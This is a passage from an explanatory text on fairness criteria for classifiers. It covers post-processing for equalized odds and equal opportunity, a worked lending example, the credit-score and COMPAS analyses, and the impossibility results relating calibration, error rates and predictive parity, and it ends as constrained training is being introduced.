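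The other objection is that both criteria treat the label as a measure of merit. The textbook accepts this but points out that the objection applies to all supervised learning, and that it may be right to stop using supervised learning where no adequate label exists. That is fair, but demographic parity still has the advantage of not using the label. Hardt and colleagues recommend the criteria for finding problems that need investigation and say that satisfying them does not prove a system fair.

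### Derived predictors

Hardt and colleagues enforce both criteria by post-processing. Their method produces a derived predictor, a decision rule that uses only an existing model's output, the protected attribute and randomness. To apply the rule, the lender needs an applicant's score and group but not their income or credit history. To build it, the developer needs to know how scores and labels are distributed in each group. Aggregate counts are enough, so a developer could compute the rule under differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person.

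Ignoring the other features loses nothing if the score is Bayes-optimal, because any rule that uses all the features can be replaced by one that performs equally well without them. When an applicant with score s arrives, the new rule picks a random person with the same score from the same group and applies the original rule to that person's features. Both people repay with probability s, whatever their other features are, so the joint distribution of decisions, groups and labels stays the same, as do the accuracy and both error rates. The new rule is a derived predictor because it uses only the score, the group and chance. Hardt and colleagues also proved that a nearly optimal score yields a nearly optimal rule.

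### Four probabilities for a yes-or-no model

Suppose the lender bought its model from a vendor and sees only "approve" or "refuse". A derived predictor then has two settings for each group a. Let uₐ be the probability of approving someone whom the model approved, and vₐ the probability of approving someone whom it refused. The new error rates are

new TPRₐ = uₐ · TPRₐ + vₐ · (1 − TPRₐ)

new FPRₐ = uₐ · FPRₐ + vₐ · (1 − FPRₐ),

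where TPR is the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. With two groups, there are four probabilities to choose. The expected cost of mistakes is also linear in them, so finding the best rule is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that standard software solves quickly. Equalized odds adds two equations, one for each rate, and equal opportunity adds only the one for true positives.

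The problem can be drawn on a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Setting u and v to 0 or 1 gives four points for each group, which correspond to refusing everyone, approving everyone, keeping the model's decisions and reversing them. Probabilities in between give every other point in the quadrilateral with these corners, and no derived predictor can fall outside it. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same point, so that point must lie where their quadrilaterals overlap.

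For the lender, the most accurate solution withdraws 9% of group A's approvals at random and approves 34% of the people the model refused in group B. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 84.9% and a false positive rate of 52.5%, and accuracy falls from 74% to 67.3%. The rule is crude because the lender cannot see which cases were borderline, so some people in group A with a score of 0.8 lose their loans.

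### ROC curves and their hulls

A lender that has the scores can choose more carefully. As it lowers its threshold, the approval rates for repayers and defaulters both rise from 0% to 100%. Plotting one rate against the other gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and each group has its own. The lender's scores take only three values, so each group's curve consists of four points.

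| Scores that get a loan | Group A: FPR | Group A: TPR | Group B: FPR | Group B: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 26.3% | 64.5% | 7.1% | 36.4% |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 57.9% | 93.5% | 28.6% | 77.3% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Choosing a threshold for each group means choosing one point on each curve. Equalized odds requires the same point for both groups, so ordinary thresholds work only where the curves meet. Two curves may meet only at the ends, where the lender refuses or approves everyone. If they cross elsewhere, that point may be a poor compromise between the two kinds of mistake. With more than two groups, all the curves are very unlikely to cross at the same point, as Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023) observe in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*.

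The lender can reach points off the curve by choosing between two thresholds at random. If it uses each threshold half the time, its error rates are the average of the rates at those thresholds. By changing the probabilities, it can reach any other point on the straight line between the two points. All such lines together fill the convex hull of the curve. In practice, the lender sets a lower and an upper threshold for a group, refuses everyone below the lower one, approves everyone above the upper one, and approves people in between with a fixed probability.

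An equalized odds rule must lie in the intersection of all the groups' hulls. The best point is always on the intersection's upper-left edge, since any point below that edge approves a smaller share of repayers while approving the same share of defaulters. At each false positive rate, this edge follows the lowest of the groups' upper edges. The lender therefore can't use its more accurate predictions for one group unless it can match that accuracy in the others.

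Equal opportunity only requires the groups' points to be at the same height, meaning the same true positive rate. If the ROC curves are continuous, every height corresponds to a threshold in each group, so two ordinary thresholds are enough. The loss of the best rule is a convex function of the shared true positive rate, so a computer can easily find the minimum by repeatedly discarding part of the range. But the lender's curves have gaps between their points, so the lender has to randomize some decisions even for equal opportunity.

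### The lender under both criteria

For equal opportunity, the solution with the smallest loss leaves group B unchanged and lowers group A's true positive rate to 77.3%, which means approving 479 of the 620 repayers in group A. The 400 repayers who score 0.8 all get loans, so the other 79 must come from the 180 repayers who score 0.6. The lender cannot tell which of the 300 people with that score will repay, so it approves about 44% of them at random.

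Raising group B's rate would add more mistakes than lowering group A's. To reach one more repayer with a score of 0.2 in group B, the lender has to approve five people on average, four of whom will default, which adds a net three mistakes. Turning away a repayer with a score of 0.6 in group A adds a net third of a mistake on average, because the lender also turns away two defaulters for every three repayers.

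For equalized odds, the lender looks for the best point in both hulls. Along the part of group A's hull where the lender approves some of the applicants who score 0.6, TPR = 0.403 + 0.919 × FPR. Along the part of group B's hull where it approves some of those who score 0.2, TPR = 0.682 + 0.318 × FPR. The lines cross at a false positive rate of 46.3% and a true positive rate of 82.9%. The lender reaches this point by approving about 63% of group A's applicants who score 0.6 and 25% of group B's applicants who score 0.2.

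| | No correction | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, A / B | 93.5% / 77.3% | 77.3% / 77.3% | 82.9% / 82.9% |
| False positive rate, A / B | 57.9% / 28.6% | 40.2% / 28.6% | 46.3% / 46.3% |
| Selection rate, A / B | 80% / 50% | 63.2% / 50% | 69.0% / 62.4% |
| Positive predictive value, A / B | 72.5% / 68% | 75.8% / 68% | 74.5% / 58.4% |
| Accuracy, A / B | 74% / 74% | 70.6% / 74% | 71.8% / 66.5% |
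| Overall accuracy | 74% | 72.3% | 69.2% |

Equal opportunity lowers the lender's accuracy by less than two points, but about 101 people in group A who would have repaid lose their loans, and nobody in group B gains one. This is the weak point in the argument about who bears the burden. Equalized odds gives group B about 124 more loans, but only 25 of those borrowers repay.

Equal error rates also don't make the lender equally accurate for both groups. Its equalized odds rule correctly classifies 82.9% of repayers but only 53.7% of defaulters, so it is less accurate for group B, which has a higher default rate. The gap in positive predictive value between the groups grows from 4.5 points to 16. This reflects the general conflict between equalized odds and calibration when base rates differ.

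### Decisions left to chance

Without a fairness constraint, randomizing decisions never makes a classifier more accurate. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, show that it can when there is a constraint. Their example uses demographic parity and two groups of equal size. The model cannot distinguish between members of the advantaged group, three-quarters of whom have Y = 1. It can divide the other group into two halves, one in which 50% have Y = 1 and one in which nobody does. A deterministic rule can satisfy parity only by accepting everyone or rejecting everyone, and either way it is wrong half the time. Accepting the better half of the disadvantaged group and a random half of the advantaged group also satisfies parity and lowers the error rate to 37.5%.

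The same problem arises with equalized odds. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) constructs a population in which the only deterministic rules that achieve equalized odds are trivial ones that treat everybody alike. In an experiment in the same paper, a randomized classifier came much closer to equalized odds than a deterministic one with similar accuracy.

Randomized decisions are hard to defend to the people who receive them. Agarwal and Deshpande note that the same person could get different answers on different occasions. Small and colleagues studied this problem in credit data from 2003, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Under one equalized odds rule, white applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both had a 50% chance of a loan, although the first was 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely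 to default as one with a score of 25. Black applicants in the random band had a 97.2% chance, a probability that no white applicant had at any score.

Small and colleagues replaced the flat probability with a curve that rises from 0 at the lower threshold to 1 at the upper one. The white applicant with a score of 49.5 was then 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one with 25, depending on the curve. Accuracy changed by no more than about 0.02 percentage points, and the groups' error rates stayed almost equal. This is to be expected, because accuracy depends only on each group's two error rates, and many different mixtures of thresholds produce the same pair of error rates when that pair lies inside the group's hull.

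There is much less freedom on the edge of a hull. The lender's solution lies on the edge for both groups, and the people whose loans it decides at random all have the same score, so no curve can rank them better. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) breaks such ties with random noise, as the parity methods described earlier do.

Another option is to give up exact equality. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) makes a randomized classifier deterministic by always choosing the more likely decision, though accuracy may fall or the groups may no longer be quite equal. This works well if the classifier is already nearly deterministic. For the lender, it would undo the correction, because rounding 63% up to 100% and 25% down to zero restores the original decisions.

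### Allowing a small gap

A more controlled way to relax the requirement is to let the groups' error rates differ by at most r. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, write this as a linear program. Each group s gets its own point (FPRₛ, TPRₛ), which must lie in that group's hull. The program minimises

c₁ · P(Y = 0) · FPR + c₂ · P(Y = 1) · (1 − TPR),

where c₁ is the cost of a false positive and c₂ the cost of a false negative. FPR and TPR are the rates for the whole population, which are weighted averages of the group rates:

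FPR = Σₛ P(A = s | Y = 0) · FPRₛ and TPR = Σₛ P(A = s | Y = 1) · TPRₛ.

For every pair of groups s and t, the constraints are

|FPRₛ − FPRₜ| ≤ r and |TPRₛ − TPRₜ| ≤ r.

Setting r = 0 gives strict equalized odds, and a large enough r removes the constraint. At values in between, each group can move closer to the point that would be best for it alone. In one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, the best rule at r = 0.05 no longer requires randomization, because every group's point lies on that group's ROC curve.

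A slack of five points raises the lender's accuracy from 69.2% to 71.5%, recovering about half of the lost accuracy. The lender then approves 29% of group A's applicants with a score of 0.6 and 2.5% of group B's applicants with a score of 0.2. Both gaps reach the five-point limit, with group A having the higher false positive rate and group B the higher true positive rate. With a slack of ten points, accuracy is 72.2% and decisions for group B don't change.

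Strict post-processing can therefore look worse than it is when researchers compare it with training methods that only reach approximate equality. In a study of 11,000 models, Cruz and Hardt compared methods at the same allowed deviation from equality, and post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat every alternative they tested. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) still uses randomized post-processing as its benchmark for equal error rates.

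Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, extend the approach to other criteria. A group's selection rate is its base rate times its true positive rate, plus its share of negatives times its false positive rate. Demographic parity is therefore also a linear condition on the groups' true and false positive rates. After choosing these rates, their method looks for the mixture of thresholds that achieves them while changing as few of the original decisions as possible.

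### The credit score study

Hardt and colleagues tested the criteria on TransRisk credit scores, which are produced by the credit bureau TransUnion and range from 300 to 850. They describe their data as a sample of 301,536 scores from 2003. The data come from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), which gives that figure as the number of people sampled, about 20% of whom had no score. *Classification* counts 174,047 people with both a score and a recorded outcome in the study's four racial groups: 133,165 white, 18,274 Black, 14,702 Hispanic and 7,906 Asian.

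A default again means one account 90 days overdue, here within 18 to 24 months of the score. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best rates, and 82% of people with that score did not default. Hardt and colleagues therefore assumed that a loan breaks even at an 82% probability of repayment, which makes approving a defaulter about 4.6 times (82/18) as costly as refusing a repayer. They compared the profit from four rules with the maximum a lender could earn by setting the most profitable threshold for each group.

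The table adds the lender from the worked example, on the assumption that a repaid loan earns as much as a default loses.

| Rule | Credit score study: share of maximum profit | Example lender: share of maximum profit | Example lender: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold for everyone | 99.3% | 100% | 74% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% | 93.8% | 72.3% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% | 82.1% | 69.2% |
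| Demographic parity | 69.8% | 88.9% | 71% |

In the credit data, equal opportunity costs 7.2% of the maximum profit, while demographic parity costs 30.2%. A single threshold costs almost nothing, but it makes getting a loan much harder for Black people who would not default than for white or Asian people who would not. Under demographic parity, the reverse is true. The equal opportunity thresholds fall between these extremes.

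Equalized odds costs the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores are most accurate for white people, who make up most of the sample. Equal opportunity lets the lender use that extra accuracy to turn away more white defaulters, but equalized odds requires defaulters in every group to be equally likely to get loans. The lender therefore has to classify everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict. This makes it more cautious, so repayers in every group are slightly less likely to get a loan than under equal opportunity.

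*Classification* notes that the losses may be overstated, because only aggregate statistics are available and so nobody could retrain the score with a fairness criterion in mind. The racial categories behind these figures are also partly estimates. They came from Social Security card applications, which offered only "White", "Black" and "Other" before 1981, so the Federal Reserve used a statistical model to predict which of those earlier applicants would have chosen a newer category, such as Hispanic or Asian. Black people and residents of poorer neighbourhoods were also less likely to have a score, and equal opportunity among people with scores does not help creditworthy people without one.

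The ranking of the criteria can also change from one case to another. Demographic parity is the most expensive rule in the credit data, but it costs the example lender less than equalized odds. That lender can reach parity by refusing 300 borderline applicants in group A, which adds 60 mistakes. Equalized odds adds about 97, about 75 of them from lending to people in group B with a score of 0.2. Equal opportunity can never cost more than equalized odds, because it drops one of the two conditions. Whether demographic parity costs more or less than these two rules depends on the base rates, the score distribution and the relative cost of the two kinds of mistake.

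## Why the fairness criteria conflict

The lender's equalized odds rule closed the gaps in error rates, but the gap in positive predictive value grew from 4.5 points to 16. In 2016, a public dispute over a criminal justice tool also centered on error rates and predictive values.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe, gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of committing another crime. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 and looked up who was charged with a new offence within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts below, with scores of 5 or more labelled higher risk. Here Y = 1 means reoffending, so a false positive is a person labelled higher risk who did not reoffend.

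| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to be labeled low risk.

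Northpointe replied that the higher-risk label meant much the same for both groups, as Chouldechova recounts in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). In each group, about six in ten people with that label reoffended, so COMPAS roughly satisfied predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were also well calibrated. Some argued for raising the cut-off to 7, but Chouldechova found that large gaps in error rates remained at that cut-off too.

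Both sides had a reasonable idea of fairness. ProPublica's comparison matters to a defendant who would not reoffend and wants the same chance of a low-risk label as any other defendant who would not. Calibration matters to judges. If a given score meant a different risk for Black and white defendants, judges would have an incentive to consider race when reading it, as Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues point out in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017).

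### Calibration against balanced average scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, asked whether a risk score could satisfy both calibration within groups and balance. Balance means that the average score of people with Y = 1 is the same in both groups, as is the average score of people with Y = 0. It is a version of equalized odds for scores.

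The proof takes a few lines. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members with Y = 1, and y the average score of those with Y = 0. The average score of the whole group is then px + (1 − p)y. If the score is calibrated, a share s of the people with score s have Y = 1, so the group's average score must equal its base rate:

px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)y = p(1 − x).

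Balance means that x and y are the same in both groups. If y were above zero, (1 − x)/y would have to equal (1 − p)/p in both groups, which is impossible because p differs between them. So y = 0 and x = 1. The scores must therefore predict perfectly, with a score of 1 for everyone with Y = 1 and 0 for everyone else.

Pleiss and colleagues make the same argument with a graph that has y on one axis and 1 − x on the other. Calibration confines each group to a line through the origin, with a slope set by its base rate. Balance requires both groups to be at the same point. If their base rates differ, the two lines meet only at the origin, where the predictor is perfect.

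The lender's scores are calibrated, so they can't be balanced. Repayers have an average score of 0.70 in group A and 0.58 in group B, while defaulters average 0.48 in group A and 0.33 in group B. The proof holds regardless of who or what produces the scores, so a human judge estimating risks faces the same limit.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to satisfying all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. How close is close? Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, split the difference between two groups into parts, and applying their formula to average scores gives an exact answer. For a calibrated score,

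p₁ × (gap among Y = 1) + (1 − p₁) × (gap among Y = 0) = (p₁ − p₀)(1 − ω),

where p₁ and p₀ are the two base rates and ω is the difference x − y within group 0. The left-hand side is a weighted average of the two gaps that balance is supposed to close. For the lender, with group B as group 0, ω is 0.25 and the right-hand side is 0.18 × 0.75, or about 13 points. The actual gaps are 12 and 16 points.

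When a calibrated score predicts badly, the gap between groups' average scores among people with the same outcome is therefore nearly as large as the difference in base rates. This is roughly what happens with reoffending. In *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, McNamara (2019) trained an ordinary logistic regression on ProPublica's data. Its average predictions were close to the observed rates, at 55% for Black defendants and 41% for everyone else. Among people who did not reoffend, the average predicted risk was 47.8% for Black defendants and 36.2% for the others. Among people who did, it was 61.5% for Black defendants and 47.4% for the others. The pattern that ProPublica found can therefore arise without anything peculiar to Northpointe's formula.

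Better prediction shrinks these gaps, whereas under demographic parity, predicting repayment perfectly would have increased the lender's loss of accuracy.

### Equal predictive values against equal error rates

The COMPAS argument was about labels as well as scores, and Chouldechova proved the corresponding result for yes-or-no decisions. In a group with base rate p, the share of people who are true positives is p × TPR, and the share who are false positives is (1 − p) × FPR. The positive predictive value, PPV, fixes the ratio of false to true positives at (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

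FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

For the lender's applicants, the formula gives a false positive rate of 1.63 × 0.379 × 0.935, or 57.9%, in group A and 0.786 × 0.471 × 0.773, or 28.6%, in group B. Both match the table in the first section. If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate but different base rates, the formula gives them different false positive rates.

COMPAS's false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times its rate for white defendants. The formula also shows this ratio as the product of three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 because COMPAS detected a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, and 0.85 because its predictive value was slightly higher for Black defendants. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value and true positive rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the false positive rates would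 still have been 44.8% for Black defendants and 27.5% for white defendants.

The one exception is a predictor that produces no false positives. Its PPV is 100% in every group, and its true positive rates can also be equal across groups, even if it misses many people. A lender that gave loans only to people certain to repay could be in this position, but the exception is of little use where no one's outcome is certain.

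Chouldechova also calculated how unequal error rates affect defendants. Suppose a court adds 12 months to the sentence of everyone labelled higher risk. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the expected difference in added time between Black and white defendants is then 12 months times the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, Black defendants would get 2.6 months more on average. If the label brings help instead of punishment, as with some tools that probation officers use to decide who needs support, the group with the higher false positive rate benefits.

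### Demographic parity against the other criteria

Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds as well. A group's selection rate, as noted earlier, is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives McNamara's result:

gap in selection rates = (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates.

The lender's equalized odds rule has a TPR of 82.9% and an FPR of 46.3% in both groups. The groups' repayment rates differ by 18 points, so their selection rates, 69.0% and 62.4%, differ by (0.829 − 0.463) × 18 = 6.6 points. When base rates differ, equalized odds gives equal selection rates only if TPR = FPR. Repayers and defaulters then have the same chance of a loan, as they would in a lottery.

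The criteria are often close to compatible. Matsui Smola and Smola proved that for any decision, the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the two gaps in error rates must be at least the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). In the COMPAS data, base rates differ by 12 points and the TPR for Black defendants is 27 points above the FPR. At that level of accuracy, a rule with equal error rates would label Black defendants as higher risk at a rate 3.3 percentage points above the rate for white defendants. The actual difference was 24 points (58.8% against 34.8%). McNamara concludes that anyone who wants equal error rates has to accept partly equalized outcomes, even if they oppose equalizing outcomes on principle.

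The remaining conflict is between demographic parity and predictive parity, and here the definition matters. A group's base rate is an average over the people selected and the people refused:

p = μ × PPV + (1 − μ) × FOR,

where μ is the selection rate and FOR, the false omission rate, is the share of refused people who have Y = 1. If μ, PPV and FOR are all the same in both groups, so is p. Unequal base rates therefore rule out the combination altogether. Not even a perfect predictor or a lottery satisfies it.

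Predictive parity in the narrower sense requires equal PPV but not equal FOR, so a lender can satisfy it and demographic parity together. Suppose our lender approves half of each group and leaves decisions for group B as they were, with a PPV of 68%. Approving group A's best 500 applicants would give a PPV of 80%. The lender can lower this to 68% by approving the 300 people who score 0.6 and only 200 of the 500 who score 0.8, but it then refuses 300 people who are more likely to repay than some it approves. The FOR would be 56% in group A and 20% in group B, meaning that these shares of the people refused would have repaid. An auditor who checked only selection rates and PPVs would miss this difference.

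### What the proofs assume

These results all apply only when base rates differ between groups. If base rates are equal, giving everybody the base rate as their score satisfies calibration, balance and demographic parity together, but such a score is useless for telling people apart. A more informative score may still fail to satisfy all three. Calibration puts both groups on the same line in Pleiss and colleagues' plot of error rates, but if one group is harder to predict, it sits further from the origin, which means its error rates are higher.

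The proofs hold even if the labels are wrong, because they apply to the data as recorded. ProPublica's label was a new criminal charge within two years, which reflects policing as well as conduct, and biased labels can create part of a gap in base rates. The records can also contain data-processing errors. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in constructing the dataset had left too many reoffenders in it. Correcting the mistake lowered the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

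This correction hardly affects the error rates, because each rate is calculated among people with the same outcome, and extra reoffenders don't change how COMPAS labelled everyone else. Predictive values depend directly on the share of reoffenders. If the overall error rates stay the same, Chouldechova's formula implies that the overall PPV falls from 61% to about 52%. The correction therefore mostly affects predictive values, the kind of evidence Northpointe used, but a lower overall PPV does not by itself mean that the gap between the groups is wider.

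The conflict also depends on whether a criterion applies to scores or to decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that calibrated scores can't have balanced averages, but decisions based on calibrated scores can still have equal error rates. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) studies calibrated scores that produce equal error rates when both groups have the same threshold.

The lender can build a score that is calibrated within each group from its equalized odds rule. In group A, it gives a score of 0.745 to everyone the rule approves and 0.342 to everyone it refuses. In group B, the scores are 0.584 and 0.20. Each score is the actual repayment rate of the people who receive it, so the scores are calibrated within each group. A single threshold of 0.5 then reproduces the equalized odds decisions without using group membership. However, the lender has used group membership and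 random draws to make the scores, and has discarded information in the process. Predictive values still differ between the groups, at 74.5% and 58.4%, as Chouldechova's formula requires.

### Calibration with one error condition

Pleiss and colleagues found that calibration is compatible with only one relaxed condition from equalized odds, and that adding a second makes the requirements impossible to meet together. A developer can equalize across groups the average score of people with Y = 0, the average score of people with Y = 1, or one weighted sum of the two kinds of error.

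Their method starts from the best calibrated score available for each group and works out the chosen error cost for both. It then makes predictions worse for the group with the lower cost. For a randomly chosen share α of that group, it replaces the person's score with the group's base rate. The score stays calibrated, because a random sample of the group has Y = 1 at the base rate. The cost rises in proportion to α, so

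α = (cost in the worse-off group − cost in the better-off group) ÷ (cost if everyone in the better-off group got the base rate − cost in the better-off group).

If α comes out above 1, no solution exists. This happens if the lender tries to equalize the average score of repayers, which is now 0.70 in group A and 0.58 in group B. Even giving everyone in group A a score of 0.62 would lower the average for its repayers only to 0.62, which is still above 0.58. Equalizing the average score of defaulters fails in the same way.

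The lender can equalize the sum of the two errors, which is 0.78 in group A and 0.75 in group B, but only by making group B's predictions worse. It replaces a randomly chosen 14% or so of group B's scores with 0.44, which is below the threshold. Roughly 68 people in group B who had been approved then lose their loans, including some with scores of 0.8, and nobody in group A benefits.

Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes one group worse off without making the other better off, and that the people it harms are chosen at random. They also prove that no other calibrated solution has lower error, so another algorithm could spread the harm differently but not reduce it.

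Their experiments gave mixed results. In the Adult income data, the method equalized false negatives between men and women, but it widened the gap in false positives and raised overall error. In the heart disease data, they counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm. Middle-aged adults and seniors already had almost the same weighted error, so little had to change. With COMPAS, they tried to equalize false positives and found no solution, because predictions for white defendants would have had to be worse than giving each of them the group's base rate. They advise choosing one of the two goals in most cases, and collecting more data or better features for the group with the higher error.

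### Restoring predictive parity after a threshold

If a score's distribution satisfies demographic parity or equalized odds, so does any decision that uses only the score. By contrast, Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, emphasise that decisions based on calibrated scores can violate predictive parity, even if the scores are the true probabilities. This happens with the example lender's calibrated scores.

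They define predictive parity strictly, as equal PPV and equal FOR, and derive the most accurate rule that achieves it. For any given selection rate, a lender gets the highest PPV and the lowest FOR by approving people from the top score down, choosing at random among those tied at the cutoff. Mixing this rule with random approval moves both values towards the base rate, so each group has a region of attainable pairs of PPV and FOR. A fair rule needs a pair that lies in every group's region. The best such pair is always on the edge of the overlap, and their algorithm searches that whole edge.

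Our lender already meets half of this requirement, because 20% of the people it refuses in each group would have repaid. Only the PPVs differ, at 72.5% for group A and 68% for group B. The optimal rule keeps group B's decisions unchanged and lowers group A's PPV to 68% by approving 75 of its 200 applicants who score 0.2, chosen at random. All 500 people in group B with the same score are still refused. Accuracy falls from 74% to 71.8%. Group A's selection rate rises from 80% to 87.5% while group B's stays at 50%, so predictive parity widens the gap that demographic parity is meant to close.

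Accuracy fell only slightly in the data that Benger and Ligett used. In the credit score study, the most accurate rule had a PPV of 91% and a FOR of 20% for white people, and a PPV of 79% and a FOR of 13% for Black people. The fair rule had a PPV of 91% and a FOR of 23% for both groups, and accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.8%. In Californian income data, with men and women as the groups, accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.7%, and gaps of about half a point remained because the scores were only approximately calibrated. In the COMPAS data, the rule is an ordinary threshold for Black defendants but requires some randomness for white defendants. With more than two groups, the regions may not overlap at all.

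Jiang and Dobriban tried to satisfy nearly all the criteria at once, allowing gaps of at most five points in selection rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and PPV. The table shows the average gaps on test data before and after, in percentage points.

| | COMPAS, two groups: before | After | Census income, five groups: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 61% | 79% | 69% |
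| Gap in selection rates | 28 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 27 | 3 | 24 | 5 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 19 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Gap in PPV | 7 | 7 | 23 | 7 |
| Gap in FOR (no limit set) | 3 | 15 | 8 | 23 |

Jiang and Dobriban treat the sevens as meeting the limit, given the variation between runs. The difference between the groups moved to the last row because, by the equation for p, a gap in base rates must appear in FOR when selection rates and PPVs are nearly equal. The accuracy figures for COMPAS also look better than they are, since predicting that nobody will reoffend would be right for 55% of the people in ProPublica's sample. The correction removed about half of the model's accuracy gain over that prediction.

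When Jiang and Dobriban also limited the false omission rate (FOR), they had to drop the conditions on selection rates and false positive rates and relax the limits to ten points. Accuracy on the income data then fell from 78% to 57%, and the gap in selection rates doubled to 48 points.

### A choice between values, or a problem with the criteria

Many researchers read these theorems as proof that someone has to make a moral choice. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that, outside a few special cases, any risk score is open to a natural complaint of bias, but they make no recommendation. Matsui Smola and Smola suggest choosing a criterion that fits the setting, for example equal error rates in criminal justice and equal selection rates in hiring.

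Ordinary training often produces calibrated scores, and *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) traces this to low prediction error, which often implies calibration under very general conditions. On this reading, a developer who trains an accurate model and stops there has usually chosen calibration over the criteria that conflict with it, perhaps without noticing the conflict.

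Matsui Smola and Smola go further and argue that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair. They represent the difference between two groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. A model meets a criterion when the arrow has no component in that direction. If the model meets every criterion on the list but the arrow isn't zero, the arrow's own direction is a further criterion that the model fails. This holds even when base rates are equal. The result is correct, but it treats any difference in the groups' features as potentially unfair, and many such differences are harmless. It is therefore a better reason to distrust a checklist than to think that every model is unfair.

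In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argue that the criteria themselves are poor measures of discrimination, so a conflict between them need not be a conflict between values. Their main objection to error rates is that they average over everyone in a group, including people far from the threshold. Suppose 500 more people with a score of 0.2 apply to our lender from group B, and it refuses them all. Group B's false positive rate falls from 28.6% to 16.7%, although the lender has not changed how it treats anyone. A gap in error rates can therefore come from differences in who applies, or whom the police arrest, even when the same standard is applied to everyone.

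They don't think calibration is enough either, because a decision-maker can satisfy it while ignoring useful information. Our lender could give every applicant in group B a score of 0.44. The scores would be perfectly calibrated, but the lender would refuse all 1,000 applicants, including the 200 who have an 80% chance of repaying. Redlining works in much the same way when a bank judges people by their neighbourhood's default rate and disregards their income.

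Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that decision-makers should estimate each person's risk as accurately as they can and treat people with similar risks alike. Their argument is strong against treating a gap in error rates as evidence of a double standard. It is weaker against using the gap to measure who is harmed by mistakes, because a person who would not have reoffended spends the same extra months in prison whether the cause is a double standard or the shape of the group's risk distribution.

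Their proposal also depends heavily on the label. By their standard, the example lender was right from the start to use a single threshold, which produced selection rates of 80% and 50%. That judgment is only as reliable as the repayment records behind the scores, and none of the statistics in this dispute can show whether those records are sound.

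## Fairness constraints during training

Group thresholds and quantile averaging correct an existing model, but a developer who controls the training can build in the fairness criterion from the start. Ordinary training searches a family of possible models for the one with the smallest error on past records. Constrained training does the same, but only among the models whose gap between groups stays within a limit. The training records must include each person's group, but the finished model doesn't need it, which matters where the law restricts decisions based on group membership.

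### Why the gap is hard to minimise directly

Suppose the lender trains a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a number d, and approves the applicant if d is at least zero. The number d is proportional to the applicant's signed distance from the decision boundary.

Training usually makes small changes to the weights in whichever direction reduces the error. This requires the quantity being reduced to respond to small changes, and a selection rate doesn't. Moving the decision boundary changes nobody's decision until it passes an applicant, and then the group's selection rate jumps by one applicant's share. The slope of the gap in selection rates is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it can't show which way to change the weights. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, add that the gap is not convex, so a search that only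 goes downhill can get stuck far from the best solution.

Like the gap, the number of wrong decisions is a step function, so ordinary training minimises a smooth loss instead. The obvious idea is to find a smooth substitute for the gap as well.

### Covariance with the distance from the boundary

Zafar and colleagues' substitute is the covariance between group membership and signed distance. Let zᵢ be 1 if person i belongs to one group and 0 if they belong to the other, and let z̄ be its average. The constraint is

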